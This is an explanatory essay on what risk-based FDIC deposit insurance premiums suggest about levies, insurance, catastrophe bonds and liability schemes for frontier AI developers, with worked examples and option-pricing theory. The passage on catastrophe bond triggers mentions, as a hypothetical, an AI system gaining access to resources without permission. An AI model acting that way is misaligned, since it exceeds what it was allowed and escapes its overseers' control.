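# Lessons from risk-based deposit insurance pricing for charging AI developers for catastrophic risk

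## Deposit insurance premiums and the idea of an AI risk levy

Deposit insurance guarantees that depositors will get their money back, up to a fixed limit, if their bank fails. In the United States, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a government agency that Congress created in 1933, provides this guarantee. Banks fund it through regular premiums, and since 1993 the FDIC has run a system meant to charge riskier banks more. Several recent proposals would similarly charge frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, according to how much they add to the risk of a catastrophe. No one has yet run such a charge for AI, but the FDIC has run its system for more than thirty years, through two waves of bank failures, and economists have had time to study its effects.

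### Why Congress insured deposits

A bank lends out most of the money it takes in, so it cannot repay every depositor on the same day. A depositor who thinks others are about to withdraw therefore has good reason to withdraw first, even if the bank is sound. An average of more than 600 American banks failed each year in the 1920s, but most were small and rural, and the failures caused little alarm. That changed in late 1930. The FDIC's history of the period describes a spiral in which depositors withdrew their deposits in cash, banks raised the cash by cutting credit and selling assets, the sales pushed down asset prices, and the shortage of cash led to more withdrawals. Some 1,350 banks suspended operations in 1930, 2,293 in 1931 and 4,000 in 1933. By the FDIC's count, depositors lost about $1.3 billion between the stock market crash of 1929 and the end of 1933.

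President Roosevelt, the Treasury Secretary and the chairman of the Senate banking committee opposed deposit insurance because they thought it would cost too much and unfairly subsidize badly run banks. Others pointed to state insurance schemes that had already collapsed, or argued that insurance would remove the penalty for bad management. Public support overcame this opposition, and Roosevelt signed the Banking Act on June 16, 1933. Coverage began on January 1, 1934, at $2,500 per depositor. According to the FDIC, only nine banks failed that year, compared with more than 9,000 in the previous four years. This comparison slightly overstates the new agency's effect, because about 4,000 of the weakest banks had closed in 1933 and never reopened, but the runs did stop. The limit today is $250,000, according to the Living New Deal's *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) (1933)*.

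### The bill and the fund

The Deposit Insurance Fund pays depositors of failed banks and covers the cost of winding those banks up. According to the FDIC's *The Deposit Insurance Fund*, the fund's income comes mainly from quarterly charges on banks, plus interest on the securities it holds. The FDIC (2026) reported 4,238 insured institutions in the second quarter of 2026.

Each bank's bill is the product of two numbers, an assessment rate and an assessment base. The FDIC quotes the rate in basis points. One basis point is a hundredth of one percent, or one cent per $100. The base measures how big the bank is. Until 2011 it was the bank's domestic deposits, and since then it has been total assets minus tangible equity, which is roughly everything the bank has financed with other people's money. A bank with a base of $1 billion and a rate of 5 basis points owes

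$1,000,000,000 × 0.0005 = $500,000 a year.

A bank with an assessment base of $1 billion would owe $500,000 at a rate of 5 basis points and $3.2 million at 32. Starting rates for established community banks range between those two figures, according to the Kansas City Fed, one of the regional banks of the US central bank. In June 2026 the FDIC proposed cutting small banks' starting rates by two basis points, which would reduce the smaller bill to $300,000. The base reflects a bank's size, while the rate reflects its risk. This distinction matters for AI because a large developer could pay far more than a small one even if the charge ignored risk.

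The FDIC judges whether its insurance fund is big enough by the reserve ratio, which is the fund's balance divided by the deposits it insures. For the third quarter of 2025, the FDIC reported a balance of $150.1 billion and a ratio of 1.40 percent. By the middle of 2026 the ratio had reached 1.48 percent, or about a cent and a half for every dollar insured. The legal minimum is 1.35 percent, and FDIC staff recommended keeping the longer-run target at 2 percent for 2026. A fund of this size is enough in most years because few banks fail at once and the FDIC recovers part of its outlay by selling failed banks' assets. But the fund has fallen short before, and at the end of 1991 the fund for commercial banks had a deficit of $7 billion.

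### What a flat rate does

For the FDIC's first six decades, the law required it to charge every bank the same rate, regardless of risk. *A History of Risk-Based Premiums at the FDIC* (Garnett, Henry and colleagues, 2020) puts the first rate at about 8.3 basis points. A flat rate has two faults, and an example with invented numbers helps distinguish them.

Suppose two banks each have a base of $1 billion. The careful one is expected to cost the fund an average of $200,000 a year, and the reckless one $1.8 million. A flat rate of 10 basis points collects $1 million a year from each, which exactly covers the expected total. But the careful bank pays $800,000 more than its expected cost, and this covers the reckless bank's shortfall. This cross-subsidy exists even if neither bank changes how it lends.

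Moral hazard means taking more risk because someone else bears part of the loss. Suppose the careful bank sees what its rival earns from risky property loans and starts making them too. Its shareholders keep the profit if the loans pay off, but the fund absorbs any loss beyond the shareholders' capital if they go bad. The premium stays at 10 basis points either way, and insured depositors have little reason to move their money to a safer bank. The 1933 critics feared this when they spoke of removing the penalty for bad management.

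A premium that rises with risk should reduce both the cross-subsidy and moral hazard. The cross-subsidy shrinks as soon as the reckless bank pays more, but moral hazard falls only if banks respond by lending differently. In December 1990, after a decade of mounting failures, the FDIC recommended risk-based premiums for both reasons, and Congress required them in the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act of 1991. According to Garnett and colleagues, the agency also saw from the start that a premium high enough to match a weak bank's risk could help push that bank into failure, and the insurer would then have to pay for it.

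### Ratings and prompt corrective action

To set premiums by risk, the FDIC used two kinds of evidence about each bank. The first was the CAMELS rating, a grade from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) that supervisors give a bank after examining it. The letters stand for capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and, since 1996, sensitivity to market risk. Examiners use judgment both in grading each component and in choosing the overall grade, which usually follows the component grades closely but is not their average.

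The other is the bank's capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses first. During the 1992 rulemaking, some commenters wanted the FDIC to use only objective figures like this one. The agency disagreed, arguing that examiners in regular contact with a bank learn things its financial reports do not show. But it also did not want to base the price on examiners' opinions alone. A weak bank can see and improve its capital ratio, and the FDIC wanted a bank that did so to be rewarded promptly. Small established banks still pay premiums based on both financial ratios and CAMELS ratings, according to S&P Global's June 2026 description of the rules.

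CAMELS ratings are confidential, and the FDIC restricts disclosure of the risk class it derives from them. Events in 1932, before the FDIC existed, suggest why. That August, Congress made a federal agency that lent to struggling banks publish the names of its borrowers. The public took a listing as a sign of weakness, runs often followed, and many banks stopped asking for help. But secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to check whether a bank's premium fits its risk.

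The 1991 law also introduced prompt corrective action, under which regulators sort banks into five zones, from well capitalized to critically undercapitalized, and impose harsher restrictions at each step down. A bank whose tangible capital drops below 2 percent faces closure unless it fixes the problem within 90 days, according to the FDIC's *A Remarkable Turnaround*, a history of the years 1992 to 1998. The rule was meant to protect the insurance fund by closing failing banks while they still had some capital left.

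The effect of risk-based premiums is hard to separate from that of prompt corrective action, because the FDIC set the capital groups for its first risk-based rates at the same thresholds that regulators used for prompt corrective action. A bank that raised new capital in 1993 and moved up a group paid a lower premium and also escaped a set of restrictions, the most severe of which was closure. If banks became safer in those years, premiums may account for only a small part of the improvement.

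### Why liability alone may not restrain AI developers

An AI developer whose product does great harm can, in principle, be sued, and the prospect of paying damages gives it a reason to take care. But its liability effectively stops at its ability to pay, and the victims bear the remaining losses. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, calls this AI's judgment-proof problem, since a party is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages for which it is liable. Friedman cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States, and argues that AI could help cause something worse than either.

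A hypothetical example shows how much this weakens the incentive. Suppose a developer could pay at most $500 billion in damages, and its models have a one-in-10,000 chance each year of causing harm on the scale of the pandemic. The expected harm is $1.6 billion a year, but the developer's expected damages are only $50 million a year because its payment is capped. A safety measure that costs $100 million a year and halves the chance of harm would prevent $800 million of expected harm a year, well above its cost. But it would save the developer only $25 million a year in expected damages, so the developer would not adopt it on the basis of liability alone.

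A charge paid in advance can get around the cap. A large company can pay $1.6 billion a year before a disaster, but no company can pay $16 trillion after one. If the charge equals the expected harm, the safety measure cuts it by $800 million, so the developer buys the measure. Unlike liability, an advance charge also doesn't require a court to find the developer responsible. Friedman's own proposal applies after the event, when other developers would cover what the responsible one cannot pay. But it uses the FDIC's formulas as the model for setting each developer's share according to its risk.

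An AI risk levy is a compulsory charge on AI developers that is meant to vary with the catastrophic risk each one creates. Legislators might call it a fee, a premium, a tax or a contribution, but the economics are much the same. It could also build up a fund for victims, though this would help very little in the largest catastrophes. A fund as large as the FDIC's in late 2025 would have covered the damage from Hurricane Katrina but less than one percent of the estimated cost of the COVID-19 pandemic. For the largest catastrophes, the case for a levy has to rest on how it changes developers' behavior beforehand.

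That case depends on two tests. The first is whether the levy charges developers according to their risk. The example above assumed a known probability of one in 10,000, but the actual probability is unknown. In a 2023 survey of AI experts that Friedman cites, the median respondent put the chance of an extinction-level event caused by AI at 5 percent, while a tenth put it at 25 percent or more. Those are guesses about AI as a whole, and the authority setting the levy would need to distinguish between companies' risks. If it cannot, it will end up charging everyone about the same. This can happen even where risks are easier to measure, as in banking. For almost ten years, more than 95 percent of insured banks paid the same rate of zero.

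The second test is whether the difference in price changes what developers do. A levy can pass the first test and still fail this one. The bank in the earlier example, with a base of $1 billion, would save $500,000 a year if safer lending lowered its rate from 10 basis points to 5. But if safer lending also meant giving up $2 million in profit, the bank would keep its risky loans and pay the higher premium, and the FDIC would have priced the risk correctly without reducing it. An AI developer would compare the saving on the levy with the cost of the safety work, including any advantage lost to competitors while the work goes on.

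Banks and AI developers differ in ways that limit the comparison. A bank's premium buys cover for its depositors, whereas a levy may buy the developer nothing. There are thousands of banks, and they fail often. United Fidelity Bank, which regulators closed in late November, was the seventh to fail in 2026 (Duster, 2026, *Federal regulators close United Fidelity in biggest U.S. bank closure since 2024*). In 1992 alone, 127 failed. There are few frontier developers and none has caused a catastrophe, so an authority that set their rates would have no failures to check those rates against.

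## Proposals to charge AI developers according to risk

There is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate risk, so anyone designing an AI risk levy needs another way to measure how much each developer creates. Proposals published since 2024 call for surveying experts, applying a formula, grading developers' safety practices or leaving the measurement to an insurer. The choice matters because a developer that wants a smaller bill will change whatever the levy is based on. If the levy is based on computing power, a developer can lower its bill by using less of it, but not by testing a model more thoroughly.

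According to a 2021 report to Congress by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combined $60 million of private liability insurance for nuclear operators, the most that insurers would then sell, with a federal promise to cover the next $500 million of damage from an accident. Operators paid the government an annual fee for this promise, known as an indemnity. The top rate in the NRC's *§ 140.7 Fees* is $30 per thousand kilowatts of thermal capacity, or $90,000 a year for a 3,000-megawatt reactor. The rate falls in steps to $6 as the indemnity shrinks, but it does not depend on how well the operator runs the plant. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, objects that such a fee could influence only how powerful operators made their reactors, which they decided once, at the design stage.

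### A fee for each training run

Trout's alternative for AI is a government scheme called the AI Disaster Insurance Program. Any developer training a model above a certain amount of "effective compute" would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. In return, the government would take over liability for disasters too large to insure. Effective compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, multiplied by a factor for how efficient the algorithms are, so a developer that learned to produce the same model with half the operations would not halve its fee.

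To set the fee, a government agency would first assign a dollar value to the harm from various disasters. It would then survey experts, perhaps once a year, on how likely each disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of compute. If the experts estimated a one in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster for a training run of a given size, a fee equal to the expected harm would be $100 million. The agency would keep the fee scale fixed until the next survey.

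Trout wants developers among the respondents because they know things about their models that outsiders do not. But they also have an obvious reason to understate the risk, and nobody can check a probability for a disaster that has not happened. Promising to reward accurate forecasters later doesn't help much. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, observes that a reward that arrives after a global catastrophe will not appeal much to experts.

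So Trout would pay respondents according to the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. It compares people's answers with one another instead of with the truth. Each respondent picks an answer to a multiple-choice question and also predicts what share of the other respondents will pick each answer. The answer then earns an information score:

information score = ln(actual share choosing the answer ÷ average predicted share)

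An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. Carvalho and Larson (2011), in *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards*, give the example of an answer that half the respondents choose when the predictions averaged 25 percent. Suppose the question is whether the chance of some disaster exceeds one in 1,000, and everyone predicts that 25 percent will say yes. If 50 percent say yes, each of them earns ln(0.50 ÷ 0.25) = 0.69 points. The other 50 percent say no, compared with a predicted 75 percent, so each of them earns ln(0.50 ÷ 0.75) = −0.41. A second component, the prediction score, penalizes inaccurate predictions and lowers everyone's score by 0.14 in this case. The final scores are +0.55 for yes and −0.55 for no, which add up to zero across all respondents. The agency would convert points into dollars, and paying more per point would give respondents more reason to research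 the question.

This should encourage honest answers because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Suppose respondents who privately believe the risk is high expect 40 percent of the group to answer "high", while those who believe it is low expect only 20 percent to do so. The average prediction for "high" will then lie between 20 and 40 percent. A respondent who believes the risk is high expects the actual share to be 40 percent, above that average, and so expects to gain by answering "high" and to lose by answering "low".

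This reasoning assumes that most other respondents are honest too. Trout would therefore give independent experts a large majority, fine respondents who collude and reward whistleblowers. Trout also offers two remedies for the developers' conflict of interest. The agency could raise the payout until it exceeds what a developer could save on its fee by lying, though this might be expensive. Or it could ignore a developer's answers when calculating that developer's own fee. But those answers would still affect its rivals' fees, so this remedy replaces the motive to understate risk with a motive to exaggerate it. Trout counts this as a defense against collusion, since each developer gains by breaking an agreement with the others, but it doesn't obviously produce honest answers.

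Repeating the survey could also weaken the incentive to answer honestly. Prelec found that the advantage of honesty shrinks toward zero when people already know how opinion is distributed, as *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) notes in applying the method to language models. Trout would bar participants from polling experts shortly before the official survey. But if the agency published its results each year, respondents would still start the next round with a good idea of what everyone thinks.

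Lehmann reviewed more than 25 mechanisms of this general kind and concluded that the experimental evidence was too sparse and weak to recommend them for policy or business yet. The main problem is that respondents rarely understand how their answers affect their pay, so the incentives have little effect. Trout reads the few available studies as consistent with the theory but agrees that more tests are needed.

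A simpler method has done better. Lehmann describes an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which 1,284 people did ten forecasting tasks. The researchers told one group that they would earn the most by matching the predictions of proven expert forecasters, and this group was significantly more accurate than people without that incentive. An agency could explain that rule in a sentence, but it would still need a reference group whose judgment respondents trusted, and nobody has a track record of forecasting AI catastrophes.

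Even if experts answered the survey honestly, a careful developer and a reckless one planning training runs of the same size would pay the same fee, because Trout's sample question concerns a model trained with a given amount of compute, regardless of who trains it. The surest way for either developer to pay less would be to train a smaller model. Trout does mention individualized fees, and the agency could ask about named companies, but the experts would then need to know what safeguards each company had in place, which is the sort of information only developers have.

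Trout would spend some of the revenue on safety research through quadratic financing, a way of matching private contributions that Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl described in 2019. Developers would contribute to research projects they found useful, and the government would top up the contributions. To set a project's total funding, the formula adds the square roots of the contributions and squares the sum. A project with a single contribution of $4 million gets no top-up, because squaring the square root of 4 gives 4 again. If four developers give $1 million each, the roots add up to 4, which squared is 16, so the project receives $16 million, including $12 million from the government. The formula favors research that several developers want, where each is tempted to let the others pay.

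Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, two of them could easily back each other's projects just to collect the top-up, and Trout accepts that the scheme would need defenses against this. If a project makes all large models safer, experts' estimates should also fall for every developer. The developer that paid for the research would get it cheaper because of the top-up, but its fee would drop by no more than the fees of rivals that contributed nothing.

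### Charging the other developers afterwards

Friedman's shared residual liability would apply only once a court had held a developer liable for a catastrophe. In the simplest version, the other frontier developers would owe the rest of the damages only after that developer had nothing left to pay with. Friedman took the idea from state guaranty associations, through which insurance companies cover the policyholders of a failed competitor.

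Nuclear operators already share losses in a similar way. The owner of each reactor site carries $500 million of private insurance, and an industry self-insurance system provides a second layer (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Congress created the second layer in 1975. If an accident exhausts the private insurance, federal regulations require the owner of every large reactor to contribute up to $158,026,000 per reactor, and at most $24,714,000 in any one year (eCFR). The cap is the same for every reactor, so a company's maximum bill depends on how many it owns. By late 1982 the two layers had grown to equal the legal limit on liability, which essentially ended the federal indemnity for large reactors.

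Friedman would instead divide the bill by risk, using a formula with inputs such as compute, parameter count (the number of adjustable values in a model) and revenue from AI products. Friedman's shorter account of the plan, *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, lists only compute and revenue. All three inputs measure a developer's size, so the formula is less like the FDIC's than it looks. In the FDIC's terms, the inputs would make a reasonable assessment base, but the plan has no rate to apply to it.

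Suppose a developer causes $600 billion of damage and can pay only $500 billion. A rival whose share under the formula is 30 percent would owe $30 billion of the $100 billion shortfall. The rival could lower its share by training smaller models, using less compute or selling less. Doubling the staff who test its models for dangerous behavior would not lower it. Larger models may be more dangerous, in which case size would be a rough guide to risk. Friedman offers these inputs only as examples, and a legislature could add a measure of safety practice, but it would first need to identify one.

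Even a formula that did measure safety would reward it only modestly. Suppose four rival developers each have a one-in-10,000 chance per year of leaving $100 billion unpaid. The industry's expected bill is $40 million a year, and a developer that cut its share of the bill from 30 percent to 20 percent would save an average of $4 million a year.

The plan could create moral hazard, because competitors would pay for part of the damage. Friedman's main answer is that competitors pay only after the responsible developer has exhausted its own resources, so it has as much to lose as before. This is convincing for that case, but Friedman also thinks it might be wise to keep some developers in business, for instance one close to a safety breakthrough, by making the others pay sooner. The plan would then rely on other safeguards, including loans that the rescued developer must repay and the risk-based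 formula, which would do little to reduce moral hazard if it measured only size.

Friedman also argues that the moral hazard already exists, because developers are judgment-proof, and that shared liability would move the unpaid cost from the public to companies that can reduce the risk. Developers could demand audits of one another, share safety tools or set up a joint insurer that charged riskier members more. This seems to be the stronger part of the case, because a developer facing 30 percent of a rival's unpaid damages has good reason to care how that rival behaves, however that share was calculated. The plan would work more through pressure from competitors than through the price.

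### Catastrophe bonds and a safety index

Insurers use catastrophe bonds to pass the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes to investors. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes similar bonds for AI catastrophes. Investors would put money into a separate legal entity, which would hold it in safe assets. The developer would pay the investors a regular return, called a coupon, that works like an insurance premium. If a defined catastrophe occurred, the entity would use some or all of the money to pay for the damage. Otherwise the investors would eventually get their money back.

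The coupon would have a base rate and a surcharge that depended on the developer's grade on a Catastrophic Risk Index, which does not yet exist. In the AI Frontiers proposal, independent assessors would grade each developer's safety practices and controls, drawing on the work of evaluation groups such as METR and Apollo Research. A developer could then lower its surcharge by improving the practices that the assessors check. This is the only design so far that prices safety practices directly.

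The sums would be small at first. AI Frontiers guesses that investors would expect to lose an average of 2 percent of their money a year. Because the risk is uncertain, they would want another four to six times that amount as compensation, for a total coupon of 10 to 14 percent. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million would support bonds worth roughly $350 million to $500 million, less than half a percent of the damage from Hurricane Katrina. A developer that halved its expected losses might halve its coupon and save $5 million a year, but AI Frontiers estimates that the leading developers already spend hundreds of millions on safety research and compliance. It thinks the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, particularly if regulators made the bonds compulsory.

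Much would also depend on what triggers a payout. Paying only after a court awards damages would be accurate but slow. A measurable trigger, such as an AI system gaining access to resources without permission, would allow quick payment, but it is hard to say in advance which events indicate a catastrophe. A trigger based on losses across the industry would avoid disputes over who was responsible, but not assigning responsibility would also weaken each developer's incentive to be careful.

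A related proposal, for AI risk bonds, would let each developer define the event that triggers a payout, and auditors would rate the result for investors. Investors lose money only when a bond pays out, so they should accept a lower return if the definition is so narrow that it almost never applies. A developer could therefore lower its bill more cheaply by narrowing the definition than by making its models safer, and the auditors would have to catch definitions that are too narrow.

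In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) doubt that the bond market could price AI risk by itself, because investors know far less than developers do and someone would still have to do the expensive work of setting standards and auditing companies. They add that catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5 percent of coverage for cyberattacks, because investors must put up the full amount in advance, which makes the bonds expensive.

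### Compulsory insurance and strict liability

A government could instead require developers to buy insurance and let insurers set the price. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* that whether such a rule did any good would depend on its details. If the law required many companies to carry about $100 million of general cover, insurers would compete on price, exclude catastrophes where they could and mostly wait to see what claims came in. The largest developers would use captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company and have little reason to challenge it.

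Trout prefers a rule that applies only to the few frontier developers and a short list of catastrophic risks, requires at least $2 billion of cover and bans captives. Insurers told Trout that a few hundred million dollars of cover might be available at 6 to 10 percent of the limit per year. At that price, $2 billion of cover would cost a developer $120 million to $200 million a year, but Trout expects the ordinary market to fail well below that amount of cover. Governments would therefore have to push developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, or force insurance companies to underwrite the risk jointly. Members of a mutual pay for one another's accidents, so they have the same reason to watch each other as under Friedman's plan. By this time Trout was working for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which stands to gain from more AI insurance.

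The nuclear industry offers some support for the idea. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers only nuclear power, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and adjusts each premium by an engineering rating based on the inspections. An operator could lower its private premium by running a plant better, while the federal fee for the same plant depended on its capacity. The private premium reflected how well the plant was run because the insurer had its own money at stake and its engineers knew what to look for.

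AI insurers may not be able to do the same soon. Trout concedes that they would struggle to judge the technical risk of a particular company and might instead base premiums on the scale of its operations and the sectors that use its products. A premium based on scale could discourage developers from deploying models too widely, but it wouldn't reward them for deploying the same models more carefully. Insurers can also refuse to cover companies that lack certain safeguards, as cyber insurers already do when they require multi-factor authentication. Such a requirement can change behavior even if every developer that meets it pays the same price.

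Liability insurance also depends on developers being legally liable for harm. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for US states proposed in July 2026, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims would not have to prove negligence. Such harm includes 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or illnesses, or more than $1 billion of property damage within a year. Each developer that contributed to the AI model could owe the full amount, but could then recover part of it from the others according to their role in causing the harm. Developers could not pass the liability on to their customers by contract.

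The bill sets no premium, creates no fund and does not require developers to buy insurance. Following the industry's usual practices would give a developer no defense in court, so it could reduce its expected costs only by making harm less likely. That incentive is better than one to reduce compute or revenue. But the bill does not solve the judgment-proof problem for the largest catastrophes, where damages would exceed what a developer could pay.

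Trout (2025) argues that compulsory insurance would work better under strict liability, because insurers would then save money mainly by preventing accidents. Where liability depends on negligence, they can also save by hiring good lawyers or by keeping industry standards low enough for their customers to meet. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues propose combining several of these designs, so that a mutual, catastrophe bonds and shared liability would absorb losses before a government backstop. In exchange, the government could require security measures or charge developers a premium. If it charged a premium, it would again face the problem of setting it according to risk.

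| Design | Who sets the price | Measure | When a developer pays | Does better safety practice lower the charge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal nuclear indemnity fee | Regulator | Thermal capacity and amount of indemnity | Before harm | No |
| Trout's AI Disaster Insurance Program | Government agency, using a survey | Effective compute and experts' estimates of disaster risk | Before harm, for each training run | Only if the survey distinguishes between developers and experts know their practices |
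| Friedman's shared residual liability | Legislators, through a formula | Compute, parameter count and revenue | After another developer causes harm it cannot pay for | Not with these inputs |
| Catastrophe bonds, as AI Frontiers describes them | Investors, with a surcharge tied to an index | Expected loss and Catastrophic Risk Index | Before harm | Yes, if the index captures it |
| Trout's compulsory insurance | Mutual or joint insurer | Inspections where possible, otherwise scale and sector | Before harm | Yes, if the insurer can judge it |
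| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Courts | Actual damage | After harm | No advance charge; safer practice makes a damages award less likely |

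## Economic theory on when a risk-based charge reduces risk

The simplest price for a guarantee is its expected loss, which is the probability that the insurer will pay multiplied by the amount it would pay. Suppose a bank has a 0.5 percent chance of failing in a given year, and its failure would cost the insurer 5 percent of the bank's liabilities. The expected loss is 0.005 × 0.05 = 0.00025, or 2.5 basis points of liabilities a year, so a bank with $1 billion of liabilities would owe $250,000 a year. Trout's fee for training runs uses the same arithmetic.

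A private insurer would charge more than the expected loss. Bank failures tend to come together in recessions, so an insurer with thousands of customers could still face many claims at once, and a fair premium includes a payment for bearing that risk. The clustering also makes it hard to tell whether a premium is high enough. The Treasury Department's *Modernizing the Financial System* (1991), which reviewed the case for risk-based premiums shortly before Congress required them, concedes that even 57 years of experience with deposit insurance could not settle that question with much certainty.

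### Deposit insurance as a put option

*An analytic derivation of the cost of deposit insurance and loan guarantees* (Merton, 1977) showed that the fair premium for deposit insurance is the price of a put option, which is the right to sell something at a fixed price even if its value has fallen. Deposit insurance in effect lets a bank's owners sell its assets to the insurer for the amount of its debts. Suppose a bank has assets of $100 million and owes $95 million, all of it insured deposits. If the assets fall to $90 million, the owners can abandon the bank. The insurer then pays out $95 million, takes over the assets and loses $5 million. If the assets rise to $110 million, the owners keep the whole gain.

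Hovakimian, Kane and Laeven (2002), in *How Country and Safety-Net Characteristics Affect Bank Risk-Shifting*, give the formula in a form that allows for dividends. Without dividends it is

p = N(−x₂) − (V/B) × N(−x₁)

where

x₁ = [ln(V/B) + σ²T/2] ÷ (σ√T) and x₂ = x₁ − σ√T.

Here p is the fair premium per dollar of debt, V is the market value of the bank's assets, and B is the face value of its deposits and other debts. The volatility σ is the standard deviation of the assets' yearly return, and T is the number of years until the insurer next checks the bank. N(x) is the probability that a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is at most x. The first term is the chance that the assets will fall short of the debts, adjusted for investors' dislike of risk. The second term subtracts the value of the assets the insurer would recover.

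The formula gives the following premiums for four invented banks that the insurer checks once a year.

| Assets | Debts | Volatility | Fair premium (basis points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $95 | 2% | 0.3 |
| $100 | $97 | 2% | 5.6 |
| $100 | $95 | 4% | 19 |
| $100 | $90 | 4% | 0.6 |

The premium rises with leverage (the share of the bank's assets financed with debt) and with volatility, but not in proportion to them. Doubling the first bank's volatility makes its guarantee more than 50 times as expensive. The fair premium also tends to rise in a slump, because asset values fall, and *Bank Deposit Insurance and Business Cycles* (Pennacchi, 2002) proposed longer contracts to steady it.

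The first bank in the table has about the same 0.5 percent chance of failure as the bank in the expected-loss example, but its premium is far below 2.5 basis points. The formula assumes that the insurer closes a bank as soon as a check finds it insolvent, so the average shortfall is about 0.6 percent of debts instead of 5 percent. An insurer that acts more slowly provides a more valuable guarantee.

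David Pyle, a finance professor at Berkeley, modeled the deposit insurer's liability in a 1984 article for the San Francisco Fed. In his model, a small change in the asset level at which regulators close a bank affected that liability 7 to 20 times as much as the same percentage change in volatility. For changes of around 20 percent, the ratio was smaller, in some cases less than two. Pyle concluded that Congress should worry more about closing banks on time than about pricing their risk.

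This is a difficulty for an AI levy. A bank's capital often runs down over months or years, which gives a regulator time to step in, but a dangerous AI model might cause a catastrophe without any comparable decline beforehand.

### What the early estimates found

Nobody directly observes the market value of a bank's assets or their volatility. Marcus and Shaked (1984) estimated both from share prices, as Hovakimian and colleagues explain. Shareholders own whatever remains after a bank has paid its debts, so a share resembles a call option, the right to buy an asset at a fixed price. A researcher can therefore use the price and volatility of the shares to solve for the value and volatility of the assets, then put those into Merton's formula.

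Marcus and Shaked found that the FDIC was charging too much on average, but that fair premiums were tiny for most banks and large for a few. Ronn and Verma (1986), in *Pricing Risk-Adjusted Deposit Insurance*, found a similar pattern after allowing for the likelihood that regulators would let a slightly insolvent bank stay open.

Estimates of how much banks should pay differed widely. According to the Treasury Department, Ronn and Verma put the average premium for large banking companies in 1983 at about the 8 basis points that banks were then paying. But Frederick Furlong, who studied 98 of the largest companies between 1981 and 1986, never got an average above 0.26 basis points. Ronn and Verma found that the ranking of banks stayed much the same when they changed their assumptions. An insurer could therefore use such a model to divide a given total among banks even if it did not know what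 the total should be.

An insurer that charges most banks nearly the same low rate has not necessarily mispriced them. Suppose that nine of ten equally large banks have a fair premium of 0.3 basis points and the tenth has one of 80. A flat rate of 8.3 basis points would cover the insurer's costs, but it would charge the nine safe banks almost 28 times too much. To price all ten accurately, the insurer has to identify the tenth bank and charge it far more than the others. On $1 billion of debts, 80 basis points comes to $8 million a year, which a weak bank might not be able to pay.

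AI risk would be hard to estimate from share prices in the same way. Banks often fail because of larger versions of the loan losses that move their shares in ordinary years, so small price movements give some information about large ones. A frontier developer's shares mostly reflect its sales and its competitors, and they cannot fall below zero whether the harm is $600 billion or $16 trillion.

### The change in the bill

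Fair pricing reduces moral hazard because the premium changes when the bank's conduct does. Suppose the first bank in the table has debts of $1 billion and is considering switching to loans that would double its volatility. The guarantee would cost the insurer about $1.9 million more a year. If the premium rises by the same amount, the bank will switch only if it expects the new loans to earn at least that much extra. Under a flat rate, its premium would stay the same, so it might switch for an extra $100,000.

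Raising the flat rate does not help. At 5 basis points the bank pays $500,000 whichever loans it makes, and at 50 it pays $5 million whichever loans it makes. The Treasury Department notes that a flat rate encourages risk-taking "regardless of the level of the premium." The incentive to be careful depends on

premium saved = assessment base × (rate if risky − rate if safe) × probability that the insurer's measure registers the difference.

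If examiners had a 50% chance of missing an improvement, a bank that stood to save $500,000 a year would expect to save only $250,000.

A high average charge raises money, but the Treasury Department points out that a premium above the competitive level acts as a tax, which would push business from banks to other lenders. It could also encourage risk-taking by reducing the future profits that give owners a reason to keep their bank solvent. An AI levy of $1 billion a year on every frontier developer might likewise slow the industry down, but it would give developers no reason to pay for better safeguards if they owed the same amount with or without them.

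### When banks know more than the insurer

A bank knows more about its borrowers than the insurer does, so the insurer may not know which rate to charge. It could let banks reveal their risk by choosing between contracts. Car insurers do this when they offer a lower premium with a high deductible, which appeals mainly to careful drivers. The Treasury Department describes a version in which banks can either hold more capital and pay a low premium or hold less and pay a high one. Safe banks should find it cheaper to raise capital and so prefer the low premium.

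*Is Fairly Priced Deposit Insurance Possible?* (Chan, Greenbaum and Thakor, 1992) considers an insurer that sets each bank's premium according to the capital the bank reports. It proves that the insurer generally cannot charge fair premiums and also get banks to report honestly. The proof assumes that each bank has private information about its risk and can take more risk once insured. It also assumes that banks operate in a competitive, deregulated market and that the insurer offers no subsidy tied to deposits.

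Suppose, with invented numbers, that an insurer offers banks two contracts. The first requires 10 percent capital and charges a premium of 1 basis point, and the second requires 4 percent capital and charges 20 basis points. A risky bank saves 19 basis points in premium by picking the first, so it will pick the second only if the extra capital would cost it more than that. In a competitive market, the extra capital may cost it nothing. Shareholders demand a higher return than depositors, but Pyle argues that this is no real cost to the bank if the higher return only compensates them for risk. If so, the risky bank picks the first contract and the insurer undercharges it. A subsidy could give the bank something to lose by lying about its risk, but its premium would then no longer be fair.

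Chan and colleagues allow one exception, when the insurer is less risk-averse than anyone else in the economy. A government might qualify, since it can spread a loss over all its taxpayers.

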